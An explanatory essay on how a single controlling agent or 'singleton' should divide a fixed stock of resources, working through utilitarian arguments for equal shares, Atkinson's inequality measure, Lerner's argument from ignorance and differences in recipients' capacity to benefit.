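# How a single controlling agent should distribute resources: equal division or concentration

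## One controller, a limited stock and many recipients

Ethics and welfare economics, the branch of economics that judges outcomes by how well off people are, both study how an agent should divide the resources it controls. In the simplest case, one agent has 100 units of something useful, such as food, money or medicine, to divide between two recipients, and nobody can overrule its decision. It could, for example, give each recipient 50 units, give one 80 and the other 20, or give all 100 to one of them.

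The same short calculation can favour giving 50 to each recipient or everything to one, depending on the assumptions. The result depends on how much a recipient who already has some units gains from more, and on what the agent counts as a better outcome.

### The single decision-maker

The large-scale version of this agent is a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It also has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory, so it can decide who gets what. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within its reach.

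"Agency" has a broad sense here. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine so powerful that nobody could thwart its plans. Bostrom even allows for a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another, provided it coordinates behaviour across the whole of society. According to the EA Forum entry on the term, humanity only has to behave roughly like a coherent agent. A singleton could contain as many independent people with conflicting aims as a liberal democracy does, and those people or their elected representatives could choose its goals.

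A singleton need not be benevolent either. Bostrom writes that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and that a bad one ruins a whole civilisation because there is no neighbouring state to overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants. LessWrong's wiki entry *Singleton* goes further and says a singleton might obliterate the civilisation it rules when it comes to power. The concept doesn't guarantee a decent distribution, so the question is what a singleton should do if it wants to use its resources as well as possible.

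Philosophers find such an extreme case useful because it removes rivalry between top-level powers. Where several states compete, each holds back resources for weapons because the others do, and Bostrom notes that arms races are costly even when no war follows. He also cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which competing colonisers of space use up the common stock. An adviser to a competing state must also consider its survival, since a state that spent its whole defence budget on the poor might not last long enough to go on helping them. A singleton has no rival to deter or buy off, so its adviser can come close to asking only which distribution is best.

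A singleton's stock is only approximately fixed, because people inside it still respond to what it offers them. If it takes from those who work and gives to those who don't, some will work less and there will be less to share. *Concavity of utility, concavity of welfare, and redistribution of income* (Kaplow, 2008) compares this loss to water leaking from a bucket. Suppose a dollar has twice the social value in a poor person's hands that it has in a rich person's. Then moving money from rich to poor is worthwhile only if less than half of it leaks away. The examples below assume no leak, so the singleton, called the controller from here on, has 100 units however it divides them.

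### A stock that nobody owns

The examples also assume that no recipient has a prior claim, which is a larger assumption than it looks. Moulin's textbook chapter *Fair Distribution* considers a similar controller on a smaller scale, a "benevolent dictator" who seeks a reasonable compromise between conflicting interests, as parents do in a family or a manager does in a firm. Moulin illustrates the difficulty with an old story about four children who each have a claim to a flute. The first has far fewer toys than the others, the second worked hard to clean and mend the flute, the third is the child of its owner, and the fourth is the one who can play it. Moulin calls these claims, in that order, compensation, reward, exogenous rights (rights that do not depend on what anyone will do with the thing) and fitness.

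In the controller's problem, nobody made or owns the 100 units, so the arguments for the child who mended the flute and the child whose father owns it don't apply. The arguments for the child with few toys and the child who plays well still do. More generally, the conflict is between making recipients equally well off and putting resources where they do the most good.

John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, called problems of this kind allocative justice. Someone must divide a given collection of goods among particular people whose desires and needs are known, and who did not produce the goods and do not cooperate with one another. *Allocative justice* (Mandle and Reidy, 2014) gives the example of a wealthy woman choosing which charities to include in her will, when none of them has a claim on her money. Rawls accepted that in such cases it is natural to divide goods by need, or even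 to maximise the net balance of satisfaction. He also thought that generalising from such cases leads to classical utilitarianism.

Partly for that reason, he refused to think about whole societies this way. The members of a society produce its goods together, under public rules, and form expectations based on them. In his view, a distribution is just if it results from a just system whose rules people have followed. He wrote that if someone asks in the abstract whether one division of a given stock among known people is better than another, "there is simply no answer to this question".

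Rawls's objection limits what the arithmetic can show. If a singleton took over the present world, the objection would apply to any plan to pool and redistribute farms, houses and savings, because people have already made or claimed them. It has much less force for things that nobody has made or claimed, such as matter and energy in distant parts of space. The controller's 100 units are best understood as unclaimed resources of this kind.

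### What a unit does for its recipient

Resources are whatever the controller can hand out and a recipient can use. A recipient is any being whose life can go better or worse depending on the share it gets. Well-being is how well that life goes for the recipient, according to whichever theory of well-being is correct. The controller can hand out only resources, not well-being itself, and recipients turn resources into well-being at different rates.

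A benefit function gives the recipient's utility for each size of share. Utility here means a number that represents well-being, although economists often use the word for one that represents preference. Moulin's examples are the pleasure a child gets from a piece of cake of a given size and a patient's chance of recovery on a given dose of a drug. Marginal utility is the extra utility from one more unit of the resource.

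The benefit function is concave if each further unit adds less than the one before, linear if each adds the same, and convex if each adds more. Moulin finds concavity plausible for cake, where the first bite is the most enjoyable, but much less plausible for antibiotics, where one pill does nothing and twenty may cure.

To compare divisions the controller also needs a rule for putting the recipients together. The simplest is the classical utilitarian rule: add up everyone's well-being and choose the division with the largest total. For two recipients with shares x₁ and x₂ and benefit functions u₁ and u₂, the controller maximises

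u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂), where x₁ + x₂ = 100 and neither share is negative.

Suppose that the recipients are exactly alike, so that one benefit function serves for both. Three different functions then lead to three different verdicts.

| Utility from a share of x | Total at 50/50 | Total at 80/20 | Total at 100/0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x (concave) | 14.1 | 13.4 | 10 |
| x (linear) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| x² (convex) | 5,000 | 6,800 | 10,000 |

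The totals can be compared only within a row, because each function has its own scale. With √x, equal shares give the largest total. A recipient's first unit adds 1 to the total and the hundredth adds about 0.05, so moving a unit from someone with 100 to someone with nothing adds about twenty times as much as it removes. The same result holds for every concave function that the recipients have in common. With x², the first unit still adds 1 but the hundredth adds 199, so the total is largest when one recipient, no matter which, gets everything.

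In the linear case every split yields a total of 100, so all splits tie. Rawls observes that a classical utilitarian appeals to equality only to break ties. The controller could choose 50/50 here without lowering the total, but the rule gives it no reason to. Under √x, the controller splits the stock evenly because an even split produces more well-being, and equality still has no value in its own right.

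Moulin presents the egalitarian rule, which aims to make the recipients' utilities equal, as a rival to the utilitarian rule. For two identical recipients, the egalitarian rule selects 50/50 under all three benefit functions. Under x², this gives a total benefit of 5,000, while giving everything to one recipient would give 10,000. Whether that loss is reasonable or absurd depends on whether the total is what matters, and no benefit function can determine that.

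The utilitarian rule is a starting point. Rawls points out that it requires a cardinal measure of each person's utility, so that the sizes of gains can be compared, and a way to match one person's scale to another's. Without both, adding u₁ and u₂ is meaningless. Rawls thought the more important question was whether anyone should maximise total or average happiness at all.

### Three places for the curve

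The √x in the table describes how a recipient's well-being depends on their share, so the controller has to quadruple the share to double the well-being. A curve of the same shape can also appear at two later points in the reasoning, where it describes something other than the recipients' well-being.

The priority view holds that a gain in well-being has more moral weight when it goes to a recipient who is badly off. A moral view also needs a rule for scoring an entire outcome, called its value function, and under that rule a world with twice as much well-being might be less than twice as good.

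The table below places a square root at each step in turn and keeps the other two steps linear.

| Where the square root applies | Score at 50/50 | Score at 100/0 |
|---|---|---|
| From resources to a recipient's well-being | √50 + √50 = 14.1 | √100 + √0 = 10 |
| From well-being to moral weight | √50 + √50 = 14.1 | √100 + √0 = 10 |
| From the whole outcome to its value | √(50 + 50) = 10 | √(100 + 0) = 10 |

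Diminishing benefits to recipients and diminishing moral weight give the same numbers but support different claims. If each extra unit benefits a recipient less than the last, the equal split contains more well-being than the unequal one. If only the moral weight diminishes, both splits contain exactly 100 units of well-being, and the equal one scores higher only because the controller cares more about gains to those who have little. Evidence that recipients benefit equally from every extra unit would refute the first argument for equal division but not the second.

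If the value of the whole depends only on the total and rises with it, the divisions rank in the same order as their totals, whether or not the relationship is curved. A curve starts to matter when the controller has to gamble between outcomes or divide its stock between rival views of what is valuable.

Many disputes about equal and concentrated shares come from confusing these steps. "Diminishing returns" can be a claim about hunger or about justice, and two people can argue without noticing that they mean different things. The confusion can also lead someone to count one consideration twice. With a square root in both the recipients and the moral weights, the equal split scores 5.3 and the unequal one 3.2, so the equal split's lead grows from 41 per cent to 68 per cent. The larger lead is correct if someone holds both views on separate grounds, but not if they entered a single intuition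 about poverty in two places.

Kaplow found a similar confusion in the economics of income tax. He argues that the shape of the benefit function is an empirical matter, while the step from utility to social welfare is a value judgment. Yet simulations of the best tax system often combine the two in a single function from a person's income to its social value. Readers may then attribute the curve to falling marginal utility, a dislike of unequal well-being, or any mixture of the two, as if they were interchangeable.

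His example shows that the two curves contribute very unequally, even though they have the same shape. If utility is the natural logarithm of income, an extra dollar adds ten times as much utility for a person on $10,000 as for a person on $100,000. But the richer person's level of utility is only 1.25 times the poorer person's, because the logarithm has already compressed the gap in income. Applying a second logarithm to utility, as a moral weight, therefore raises the social value of the poorer person's dollar only from 10 to 12.5 times that of the richer person's. In terms of the leaky bucket, a controller that would have accepted a loss of up to 90 per cent in the transfer will now accept up to 92 per cent.

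How unequal they are depends on the units of income, as Kaplow warns. With income in thousands of dollars, the same formula makes the richer person's utility twice the poorer person's, and the moral weight then doubles the ratio from 10 to 20. The choice of units in effect decides which income counts as zero utility, the level below which a life would not be worth living. Kaplow thinks that where this level lies is a question of fact, and that how people respond to risks of death is one source of evidence.

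## The argument for equal shares from diminishing marginal utility

The argument behind the 50/50 split under √x is about two centuries old. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, set it out in *Pannomial Fragments*, his notes towards a complete code of law. He held that each "particle" of wealth brings less happiness than the one before, and he doubted whether ten thousand times the wealth would bring even twice the happiness. By his count, giving one particle to each of 10,000 people produces 5,000 times as much happiness as giving all 10,000 to one person, because the total gain is 10,000 units of happiness rather than two.

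The argument became a standard part of welfare economics early in the twentieth century. Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*, wrote that moving income from a rich man to a poor man "of similar temperament" satisfies more intense wants at the expense of less intense ones, and so must raise the sum of satisfaction, provided the nation's total income does not shrink. Dalton (1920), in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, stated that a given total income yields the most welfare when all incomes are equal, if welfare adds up across persons, income has the same relation to welfare for everyone, and each person's marginal welfare falls as income rises.

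### The five premises

For a controller dividing a stock among a given set of recipients, the full list is:

1. It makes sense to add the utilities of different recipients, and a larger sum is better.
2. Each recipient's utility depends only on its own share.
3. All recipients have the same benefit function.
4. That function is strictly concave.
5. The size of the stock does not depend on how the controller divides it.

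Moulin's *Cardinal Welfarism* gives a reason to add utilities rather than combine them in some other way. If a recipient is equally well off under two divisions, it seems that the controller should be able to ignore that recipient when choosing between them, however high or low the recipient's utility is. Moulin reports a theorem that any continuous ranking with this property amounts to adding up one number for each recipient.

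However, the theorem supports less than the premise claims. The number added up for each recipient could be the recipient's utility, the logarithm of that utility, or its square. If it is the square, the controller would do best to give all the utility to one recipient. Adding the utilities themselves is a further choice, which classical utilitarians make.

People can have a common benefit function even if they like different things. Page (1979), in *Utilitarian Arguments for Equality*, points out that the function concerns only total resources, so one person can spend an income on snails and another can spend the same income on grits, and both can benefit equally. The assumption of a common function is harder to defend when happiness also depends on things like health and friendship. If money gives more pleasure to someone who has friends to spend it on, two people with the same tastes can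 still gain different amounts from the same sum.

### Two proofs

The first proof starts from any unequal division, in which a richer recipient has share r and a poorer one has share p. If the agent moves an amount t, smaller than the gap r − p, from the richer recipient to the poorer, the poorer one gains u(p + t) − u(p) and the richer one loses u(r) − u(r − t). Both changes cover t units, but the poorer recipient's units lie lower on the same utility curve, where each unit adds more, so the gain exceeds the loss and total utility rises. With an 80/20 division and u(x) = √x, moving one unit lowers the richer recipient's utility by 0.056 and raises the poorer one's by 0.110.

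The controller can reach equal shares by repeating such transfers. Each time, it picks one recipient above the average share and one below it, and moves units from the first to the second until one of them has exactly the average. With n recipients, this takes at most n − 1 transfers. Each transfer raises total utility, so equal shares produce more total utility than any other division.

Dalton noted a limit on the size of a transfer. If one recipient has 80 and the other has 20, the best transfer is 30, half the gap. A transfer of 60 swaps their shares and leaves total utility unchanged.

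One of Bentham's examples falls exactly at that limit. He imagined £1 a year passing from someone with £100,000 to someone with £99,999, and concluded that the sum of happiness would fall. The transfer only swaps their incomes, so if both have the same benefit function, the swap itself leaves the sum unchanged. Any loss must have another source, probably the pain of disappointed expectation, which Bentham elsewhere in *Pannomial Fragments* wanted property law to prevent. A controller handing out units that nobody yet holds or expects causes no such pain.

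The second proof uses calculus. McGraw Hill's *The case for equality*, a short textbook note, works through it for two people. If one recipient gets x and the other gets the rest, the total utility is

u(x) + u(100 − x).

At the best division, a small change in x must make no difference to the total, so the derivative is zero:

u′(x) = u′(100 − x).

Here u′ is marginal utility. Strict concavity means that u′ falls as a share grows, so two shares have the same marginal utility only if they are the same size, which gives x = 50. This point is a maximum because marginal utility is falling for both recipients. With n recipients, the same reasoning gives each of them 100/n.

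The transfer proof also covers utility curves with kinks, where marginal utility jumps and the calculus fails. But the calculus gives the controller a rule that still applies when recipients differ in how much they gain from resources. The controller should equalise their marginal utilities, although their shares will no longer be equal.

If the common function is concave but flat in places, equal shares are still among the best divisions but may tie with others. For example, if units after a recipient's thirtieth add nothing, 50/50, 60/40 and 70/30 all produce the same total.

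### What an unequal division costs

The proofs show that equal shares are best without showing how much worse the alternatives are. To work that out, the controller needs a particular curve. Economists often use a family in which marginal utility is x^(−η), where η is the curvature. Doubling a share halves marginal utility at η = 1 and cuts it to a quarter at η = 2. The benefit functions are

u(x) = x^(1−η) / (1 − η) when η is not 1, and u(x) = ln x when η = 1.

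Apart from a constant factor, √x is the case η = 0.5.

At η = 0.5, an 80/20 split gives a total of √80 + √20 = 13.42. Two equal shares of 45 give the same total, 2√45 = 13.42, so the controller could discard 10 of its 100 units, divide the rest equally, and do no worse. The table gives the equal share that produces the same total as each unequal division. Dividing all 100 units equally would give each recipient 50.

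| Division of 100 units | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 48.0 |
| 80/20 | 45.0 | 40.0 | 32.0 |
| 99/1 | 30.0 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The economist Anthony Atkinson built a measure of inequality on this matching share in 1970 and called it the equally-distributed equivalent. Aaberge et al. (2017) credit his paper with radically changing how economists think about measuring inequality, and add that Kolm had independently published similar ideas in 1969. For two shares, the formula for the equivalent is

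e = [(x₁^(1−η) + x₂^(1−η)) / 2]^(1/(1−η)).

At η = 1 it becomes the geometric mean, √(x₁x₂). Crooked Timber's *Economics in Two Lessons* (2015) explains that this mean is attractive because it rises by the same proportion as incomes when they all rise by the same proportion, and falls further below the ordinary average as incomes become more unequal.

Atkinson's index is the proportion by which the equivalent falls short of the average share, here 1 − e/50. For the 80/20 split, it is 0.10, 0.20 and 0.36 at the three curvatures. In *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, Creedy (2021) treats η as the value judgment of an independent judge who is averse to inequality, whereas in the controller's problem η describes how recipients benefit from resources.

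Dalton had proposed a different measure, the total welfare possible under equal shares divided by the actual total. Unlike Atkinson's index, it can change with the unit used to count the resource. With logarithmic utility, Dalton's ratio for an 80/20 split is 1.060. If the controller counts the same stock in tenths of a unit, so that the shares are 800 and 200, the ratio drops to 1.037, although nobody has gained or lost anything. Atkinson's index is 0.20 either way, because it is based on a ratio of amounts of the resource, not amounts of utility.

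The table also shows that small departures from equality waste little. At η = 1, a 60/40 split wastes the equivalent of one unit per recipient, while an 80/20 split wastes ten, so tripling the gap between the shares increases the waste tenfold. Near equality, the recipients' marginal utilities are almost the same, so moving a few units the wrong way reduces total utility only slightly. A controller that can't measure shares precisely therefore needn't worry much about small errors.

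When the gap in wealth is very large, redistribution can avoid lowering total utility even if nearly all the money is lost in the transfer. Quiggin, in *The limitarian implications of utilitarianism*, scores wealth by its base-10 logarithm, so a fortune of $100 billion contributes 11 to the total and a fortune of $1 million contributes 6. Cutting the larger fortune to the smaller therefore lowers the total by 5. Raising the wealth of 5,000 other people by about 0.23 per cent each would offset that loss. If each of them had $100,000, those increases would cost about $1.2 million altogether.

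Concavity alone shows which division is best, but it doesn't always rank the others. A Lorenz curve plots the share of the total held by the poorest recipients as recipients are added from poorest to richest. As Joseph Stiglitz recalls in *Simple Formulae for Optimal Income Taxation and the Measurement of Inequality*, when two divisions have the same total, one scores higher on every inequality-averse sum if and only if its Lorenz curve lies inside the other's.

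Suppose the controller must choose between giving three recipients 12, 44 and 44 units or giving them 20, 20 and 60. The poorest recipient gets more in the second division, but the poorest two together get more in the first, so the Lorenz curves cross. At η = 0.5, the first division has the higher total utility, 16.73 against 16.69. At η = 1, the second is better, giving the same total utility as 28.8 units each, against 28.5 each for the first.

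Pigou had suggested a simpler test, the average squared distance from the mean. He argued that reducing this figure will probably, though not necessarily, increase total satisfaction. Dalton replied that the argument is strong only when incomes are already close together. The three-way example supports Dalton, because 12/44/44 has the smaller average squared distance but gives less total utility under the logarithm.

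### Equality as a means

None of the five premises counts equality as good in itself. Dalton compared unequal incomes to uneven rainfall across farmland, which a farmer objects to because it reduces the crop. Bentham treated equality, security, subsistence and abundance as subordinate ends, which stand "in the character of means" to the greatest happiness. *A Note about Bentham on Equality and about the Greatest Happiness Principle* (1973) names A. J. Ayer, Leslie Stephen and John Plamenatz among those who read Bentham as caring about distribution only so far as it affects total happiness.

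Diminishing marginal utility gives the controller no reason to equalize shares by destroying resources. Suppose it has divided 100 units 80/20 and can't move units between the recipients, but can destroy 60 of the richer one's units, leaving each with 20. If a recipient with x units has utility √x, total utility would fall from 13.4 to 8.9, and the poorer recipient would be no better off. Someone who values equality for its own sake has at least some reason to destroy the units, though perhaps a weak one.

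A controller that accepts the argument must depart from equal shares whenever another division yields more total utility. That can happen if recipients care about one another's shares, or if giving some of them more increases the stock of resources.

### Recipients who compare their shares

People often mind having less than those around them, so their utility can depend on others' shares as well as their own. To isolate this effect, suppose that two recipients each gain 1 unit of utility per unit of resources, but the one with less loses 0.2 for every unit by which the other is ahead. If 100 units are divided 80/20, the richer recipient has a utility of 80 and the poorer has 20 − 12 = 8, for a total of 88. At 50/50 the total is 100. Without the loss from having less, the two divisions would have the same total.

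If recipients dislike having less than others, equal shares can be best even when benefits are linear. This holds for any number of recipients, because every gap between two of them lowers total welfare and only equal shares leave no gaps. When benefits are also concave, both effects favor equal shares.

Recipients may also enjoy being ahead. If the recipient who is ahead gains 0.2 for each unit of the gap and the other loses 0.2, the two effects cancel. If the gain is 0.3 instead, the total is 106 for the 80/20 split and 110 when one recipient gets everything. Concern about relative position favours equality only if recipients lose more from being behind than they gain from being ahead. With concave benefits, the controller would also have to weigh the pleasure of being ahead against the loss from unequal shares.

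Pigou thought that people's tendency to compare their wealth with others' strengthened the case for taking from the rich. He quoted John Stuart Mill's remark that "Men do not desire to be rich, but to be richer than other men." He also cited Eugenio Rignano, who claimed that a man who wants to appear worth twice as much as his neighbour is just as satisfied with ten things to the neighbour's five as with a hundred to fifty. Pigou argued that the rich would therefore keep much of the satisfaction they get from their money if all of them lost some of it together.

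This supports large transfers from the rich to the poor, but not complete equality. In Rignano's example, the two men's possessions shrink tenfold and the ratio between them stays at two to one. Equal shares would remove this difference and the satisfaction that Pigou expected to survive the reduction. Whether that would be a net loss depends again on how much the man with five things minded having half as much as the other.

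A controller may be able to avoid the problem if recipients live too far apart to learn what the others received. They can't resent or enjoy shares they don't know about, so the premise that utility depends only on one's own share is close to true for them.

### When the stock depends on how it is divided

Bentham rejected the levelling of fortunes, although his own argument led to it. He wrote that if a legislator considered only the immediate effects, there would be reason enough to take wealth from the richest until fortunes were equal or nearly so. But he argued that a general policy of levelling would alarm everyone who owned anything. It would also end all inducement to work, because nobody could expect to enjoy what their labour produced, and eventually people would starve. He recommended instead a scale of fortunes that runs from the poorest to the richest in as many small steps as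 possible.

Atkinson's equivalent can be used to estimate roughly how much an unequal division must increase production to be justified. Suppose equal shares would leave the controller with 100 units to divide between two recipients, and one of them would produce more if promised 80 per cent of the total. At η = 1, the promise increases total utility only if it raises the stock above 125 units, since shares of 100 and 25 give the same total utility as two shares of 50. At η = 0.5 the stock must exceed 111 units, and at η = 2 it must exceed 156. These figures leave out the burden of the extra work on the producer, which would raise all three.

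Page considered the assumption of fixed resources the most troubling in the argument. He described a 1971 model by the economist James Mirrlees in which people differ in skill and choose between work and leisure. Under one set of assumptions, the best tax in that model is roughly proportional to income, with rates that tend to fall as income rises, so it might redistribute little or nothing.

Page answered that such results depend heavily on how much high earners cut back their work when taxes rise. A tax makes an extra hour of work less rewarding, but it also leaves people poorer, and some respond by working more. Experiments with guaranteed incomes in several American states suggested that work did not respond very strongly to income. He had only fragmentary evidence that high earners keep working hard at high tax rates. He concluded that welfare would probably be greatest if incomes were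 considerably more equal than in the United States in 1979, but not completely equal. His evidence is nearly fifty years old and concerns tax changes within a market economy, which are far smaller changes than complete equalisation.

A singleton escapes some of these costs. Rich recipients can't take their money or skills to a state with lower taxes, because no such state is within reach. Investment need not fall either, because the singleton can invest on everyone's behalf and divide only what is left for consumption. Page similarly suggested that a state could do more of the investing if private saving fell. This answers a commenter on Quiggin's post who objected that a fortune invested in firms pays other people's wages, and that only what the rich consume matters for welfare. Pigou likewise tied welfare to the income people consume rather than the income they receive.

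Other losses depend on what the controller knows. Page mentions that taxing ability would be better than taxing earnings, if it were feasible. A tax on earnings discourages extra work, while a tax on ability does not, because it stays the same however much someone works. To tax ability, even a controller with no rivals would have to know what each recipient could produce, and able recipients would have a motive to hide it.

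If the recipients produce the resources themselves, a singleton still has to give them a reason to work. Page suggests relying more on patriotism, community feeling and social approval, but concedes that these motives are less precise than pay and convey less information about what work is needed. The singleton could force people to work, but their misery would reduce the total utility it wants to maximise.

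Expectations of redistribution may cause more problems for a single controlling agent than for an ordinary government. *The Economics of Welfare* has a separate chapter on how the expectation of levies on the rich affects national income, since people who see a levy coming can change their plans before it arrives. If the controller divides an unclaimed stock once, without warning, people can't change their plans in advance. But afterward, recipients will wonder whether it will divide everything again. The controller can promise not to, but no higher authority can enforce that promise, and recipients who expect a second equal division have less reason to build up anything that the controller could pool.

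## When some recipients benefit more than others

The case for equal shares assumes that a share of a given size benefits every recipient equally. If recipients differ, equalising their marginal utilities usually requires unequal shares.

The economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth drew that conclusion in *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), where he looked for the distribution of means that would bring about "the greatest possible happiness". He argued that those with a greater capacity for pleasure should have more means, and more pleasure as a result. He thought that this capacity depended on a being's place in the evolutionary order. Among humans, he thought it differed roughly by class, because members of the higher classes tended to inherit more of it.

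Edgeworth described his deduction as perhaps only negative, since it mainly refuted the assumption that utilitarianism must imply equality. That refutation is sound, but his claim about classes doesn't follow from it. The mathematics takes everyone's capacity as given, so it would justify privileges for any group assumed to be the most capable.

Suppose one recipient gets utility √x from a share of x, and a second, abler recipient gets 2√x. If the controller divides 100 units equally, the total utility is 7.1 + 14.1 = 21.2. If it gives the abler recipient 80 units and the other 20, the total is 17.9 + 4.5 = 22.4, the most any division can produce. But if it mistakenly gives the less able recipient 80 and the abler one 20, the total is only 17.9.

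### Dividing without knowing who is abler

Abba Lerner argued in *The Economics of Control* (1944) that people may differ in their capacity to enjoy income, but nobody can measure that capacity. A planner who departs from equal incomes is therefore as likely to favour the wrong people as the right ones, and a wrong guess does more harm than a right guess does good. Meade (1945), in *Mr. Lerner on "The Economics of Control"*, called this an "interesting and elegant proof".

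In the example, moving from 50/50 to 80/20 raises the total by 1.1 if the controller guesses right and lowers it by 3.3 if it guesses wrong. A controller that picks the favoured recipient by flipping a coin gets 20.1 on average, against 21.2 from equal shares. Because marginal utility falls, each further unit taken from one recipient is a larger loss, and each further unit given to the other is a smaller gain. This reduces the benefit of a right guess and increases the loss from a wrong one.

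Friedman (1947), in *Lerner on the Economics of Control*, thought Lerner's argument was not rigorous because it relied on "equal ignorance", and showed how to repair it. He assumed instead that income is statistically independent of capacity, so the distribution of incomes would be the same among people at each level of capacity.

The proof then takes three steps:

1. Everyone in a class has the same benefit function, so equal incomes within the class give it the highest total.
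2. Since income is unrelated to capacity, every class has the same average income.
3. Equal incomes within each class therefore mean equal incomes throughout society.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 recipients of each kind, and half of each kind have 80 units while the other half have 20, for an average of 50. The average total benefit per pair, with one recipient of each kind, is 20.1. Equalising within each kind raises it to 21.2. In a large population, the controller's result will be close to the coin-flip figure.

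Friedman's version assumes nothing about what a planner believes, but it requires that income and the capacity to benefit from it be unrelated in fact. They may be related in a market economy, because people who get more out of money have more reason to pursue it. People with high incomes may therefore have a somewhat greater capacity to benefit than people with low incomes.

Equal shares also stop being best once the controller has some information about which recipient is more able. An 80/20 split beats equal shares only if the controller identifies the more able recipient more than about 74 per cent of the time, but splits closer to equal require less accuracy.

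| Division, with the larger share going to the recipient the controller thinks abler | Total if right | Total if wrong | Accuracy needed to beat 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 21.28 | 21.14 | 51% |
| 60/40 | 21.82 | 20.40 | 58% |
| 70/30 | 22.21 | 19.32 | 65% |
| 80/20 | 22.36 | 17.89 | 74% |

At equal shares, the abler recipient's marginal utility is twice the other's. Moving one unit to the abler recipient therefore gains almost as much as moving it to the other loses, so a controller that identifies the abler recipient slightly more than half the time should move a little towards the one it favours. If its accuracy is p, the favoured recipient's expected capacity is 1 + p and the other's is 2 − p. The best shares are in the ratio ((1 + p)/(2 − p))², which is about 57/43 at 60 per cent accuracy and 75/25 at 90 per cent.

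Weak information helps little, however. At 60 per cent accuracy, the best division raises the expected total only from 21.21 to 21.26. If finding out who is probably more able uses up even half of one per cent of the stock, the controller would do better to skip the inquiry and divide equally.

### From ignorance to even odds

Lerner's critics objected that not knowing who would benefit more does not justify treating each possibility as equally likely. In his review of *The Economics of Control*, Stigler (1945) complained that the argument rested on "an obsolete hedonism and a dubious probability theory", and he found it unnecessary as well as unconvincing. Stewart (2021), in *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity*, quotes a similar objection from I. M. D. Little, who wrote in 1950 that only complete ignorance can follow from complete ignorance. *Generalized Probabilistic Egalitarianism* (2007),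 which extends Lerner's theorem, calls equal likelihood his most controversial assumption.

The controller can partly avoid the objection by flipping a coin to decide who gets 80 units, because nobody then has to turn ignorance into a probability. The chance of favouring the abler recipient is one half whatever the facts are, and the expected total is 20.1. This shows that equal shares are better than an unequal division by lottery, but not that they are better than giving one recipient 80 units without a lottery or any evidence.

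According to Stewart, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proved a result in 1973 that also covers this case: equal shares have the best worst case, provided that any recipient might have any of the benefit functions. Choosing the option with the best worst case is called maximin. In the example, equal shares give 21.2 whichever recipient is abler, while an 80/20 split could give as little as 17.9.

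Sen's result follows from Lerner's. Equal shares give the same total under every possible matching of recipients to benefit functions. An unequal division can give different totals under different matchings, but by Lerner's theorem, their average across all matchings is no higher than the total from equal shares. The lowest total can't exceed the average, so it can't exceed the total from equal shares either.

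The weakness is in maximin itself, which considers only each option's worst case. Stewart gives an example with 100 possible states of the world. One option pays a vast sum in 99 of them and almost nothing in the last. The other pays almost nothing in all 100, but maximin selects it because that amount is slightly more than the first option's worst result.

Stewart also tries a less restrictive way to represent ignorance. His planner uses every possible probability at once, from certainty that one recipient is more able to certainty that the other is. Suppose one recipient gets utility x from a share of x and the other gets √x. Splitting 100 units into 99.75 and 0.25 gives a total utility of 100.25 if the first recipient gets the larger share and 10.2 if the second does. Equal shares give 57.1 either way.

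A rule that compares worst cases favors equal shares here, while one that compares best cases favors the lopsided split. A third rule permits any option that is best under at least one of the probabilities, which includes both divisions. Under complete ignorance, then, most of the rules Stewart considers permit equal shares but usually don't require them. A controller that cares a great deal about avoiding the worst result has the clearest reason to divide equally.

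### Two ways of being abler

A singleton might know much more than the planner Lerner had in mind. Friedman argued that anyone who relies on Lerner's argument must be prepared for a planner who can measure capacities, because talk of capacities is meaningless unless someone could, at least in principle, find out what they are. He also thought that if capacities matter when nobody can measure them, they must still matter when someone can. He concluded that the argument made equality look more fundamental than the total satisfaction it was supposed to serve.

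What a well-informed controller should do depends on how the abler recipient is abler. In one model, capacity multiplies utility. A recipient with capacity a gains a times as much from a further unit as an ordinary recipient with the same share, so marginal utility is a·x^(−η), where η is the curvature. At the best division, both recipients have the same marginal utility:

a₁x₁^(−η) = a₂x₂^(−η), so x₁/x₂ = (a₁/a₂)^(1/η).

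In the other model, capacity multiplies the resources themselves. A share of x does as much for this recipient as a share of ax does for an ordinary one, so its utility is u(ax). Its marginal utility is a·(ax)^(−η), which simplifies to a^(1−η)·x^(−η), and the best shares satisfy

x₁/x₂ = (a₁/a₂)^((1−η)/η).

The table applies both formulas to a recipient with twice the capacity of the other. The abler recipient's share comes first.

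| Curvature | Capacity multiplies utility | Capacity multiplies resources |
|---|---|---|
| η = 0.5 | 80/20 | 66.7/33.3 |
| η = 1 | 66.7/33.3 | 50/50 |
| η = 2 | 58.6/41.4 | 41.4/58.6 |

When capacity multiplies utility, the abler recipient gets the larger share at every curvature. A steeper curve only brings the shares closer together.

When capacity multiplies resources, a difference in efficiency has two opposing effects. Each unit does twice as much for the more efficient recipient, which is a reason to give it more. But an equal share also takes that recipient further along its curve, where additional resources add less. At η = 1 the two effects cancel, so the controller can ignore differences in efficiency. Above η = 1 the second effect is larger, so the less efficient recipient gets more.

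Even then, the efficient recipient ends up better supplied, because the controller only partly compensates for the other recipient's inefficiency. At η = 2, the efficient recipient's 41.4 units have the same effect as 82.8 units would have for the other recipient, which receives 58.6.

Two people eating the same meal can illustrate both models. If one of them enjoys every mouthful twice as much as the other, capacity multiplies utility, which is a reason to give that person a larger helping. If they enjoy eating equally but one has a smaller body and needs half as much food, capacity multiplies resources, and that person may be full sooner.

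Recipients also have a reason to misrepresent their capacity, and how they would do so depends on the formula. Each recipient gains by seeming to enjoy things intensely if capacity multiplies utility, but by seeming inefficient if it multiplies resources and the curvature is above 1. Asking recipients is therefore a poor way to measure capacity, and the controller would need evidence that they couldn't easily fake.

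### A disabled recipient

Sen (1979) objected to utilitarianism in *Equality of What?* using a more ordinary difference in capacity. In his example, a disabled person gets half as much utility from any level of income as another person, the "pleasure-wizard". A utilitarian would give the pleasure-wizard more income. The disabled person would then be worse off twice over, with less income and less utility from any given income.

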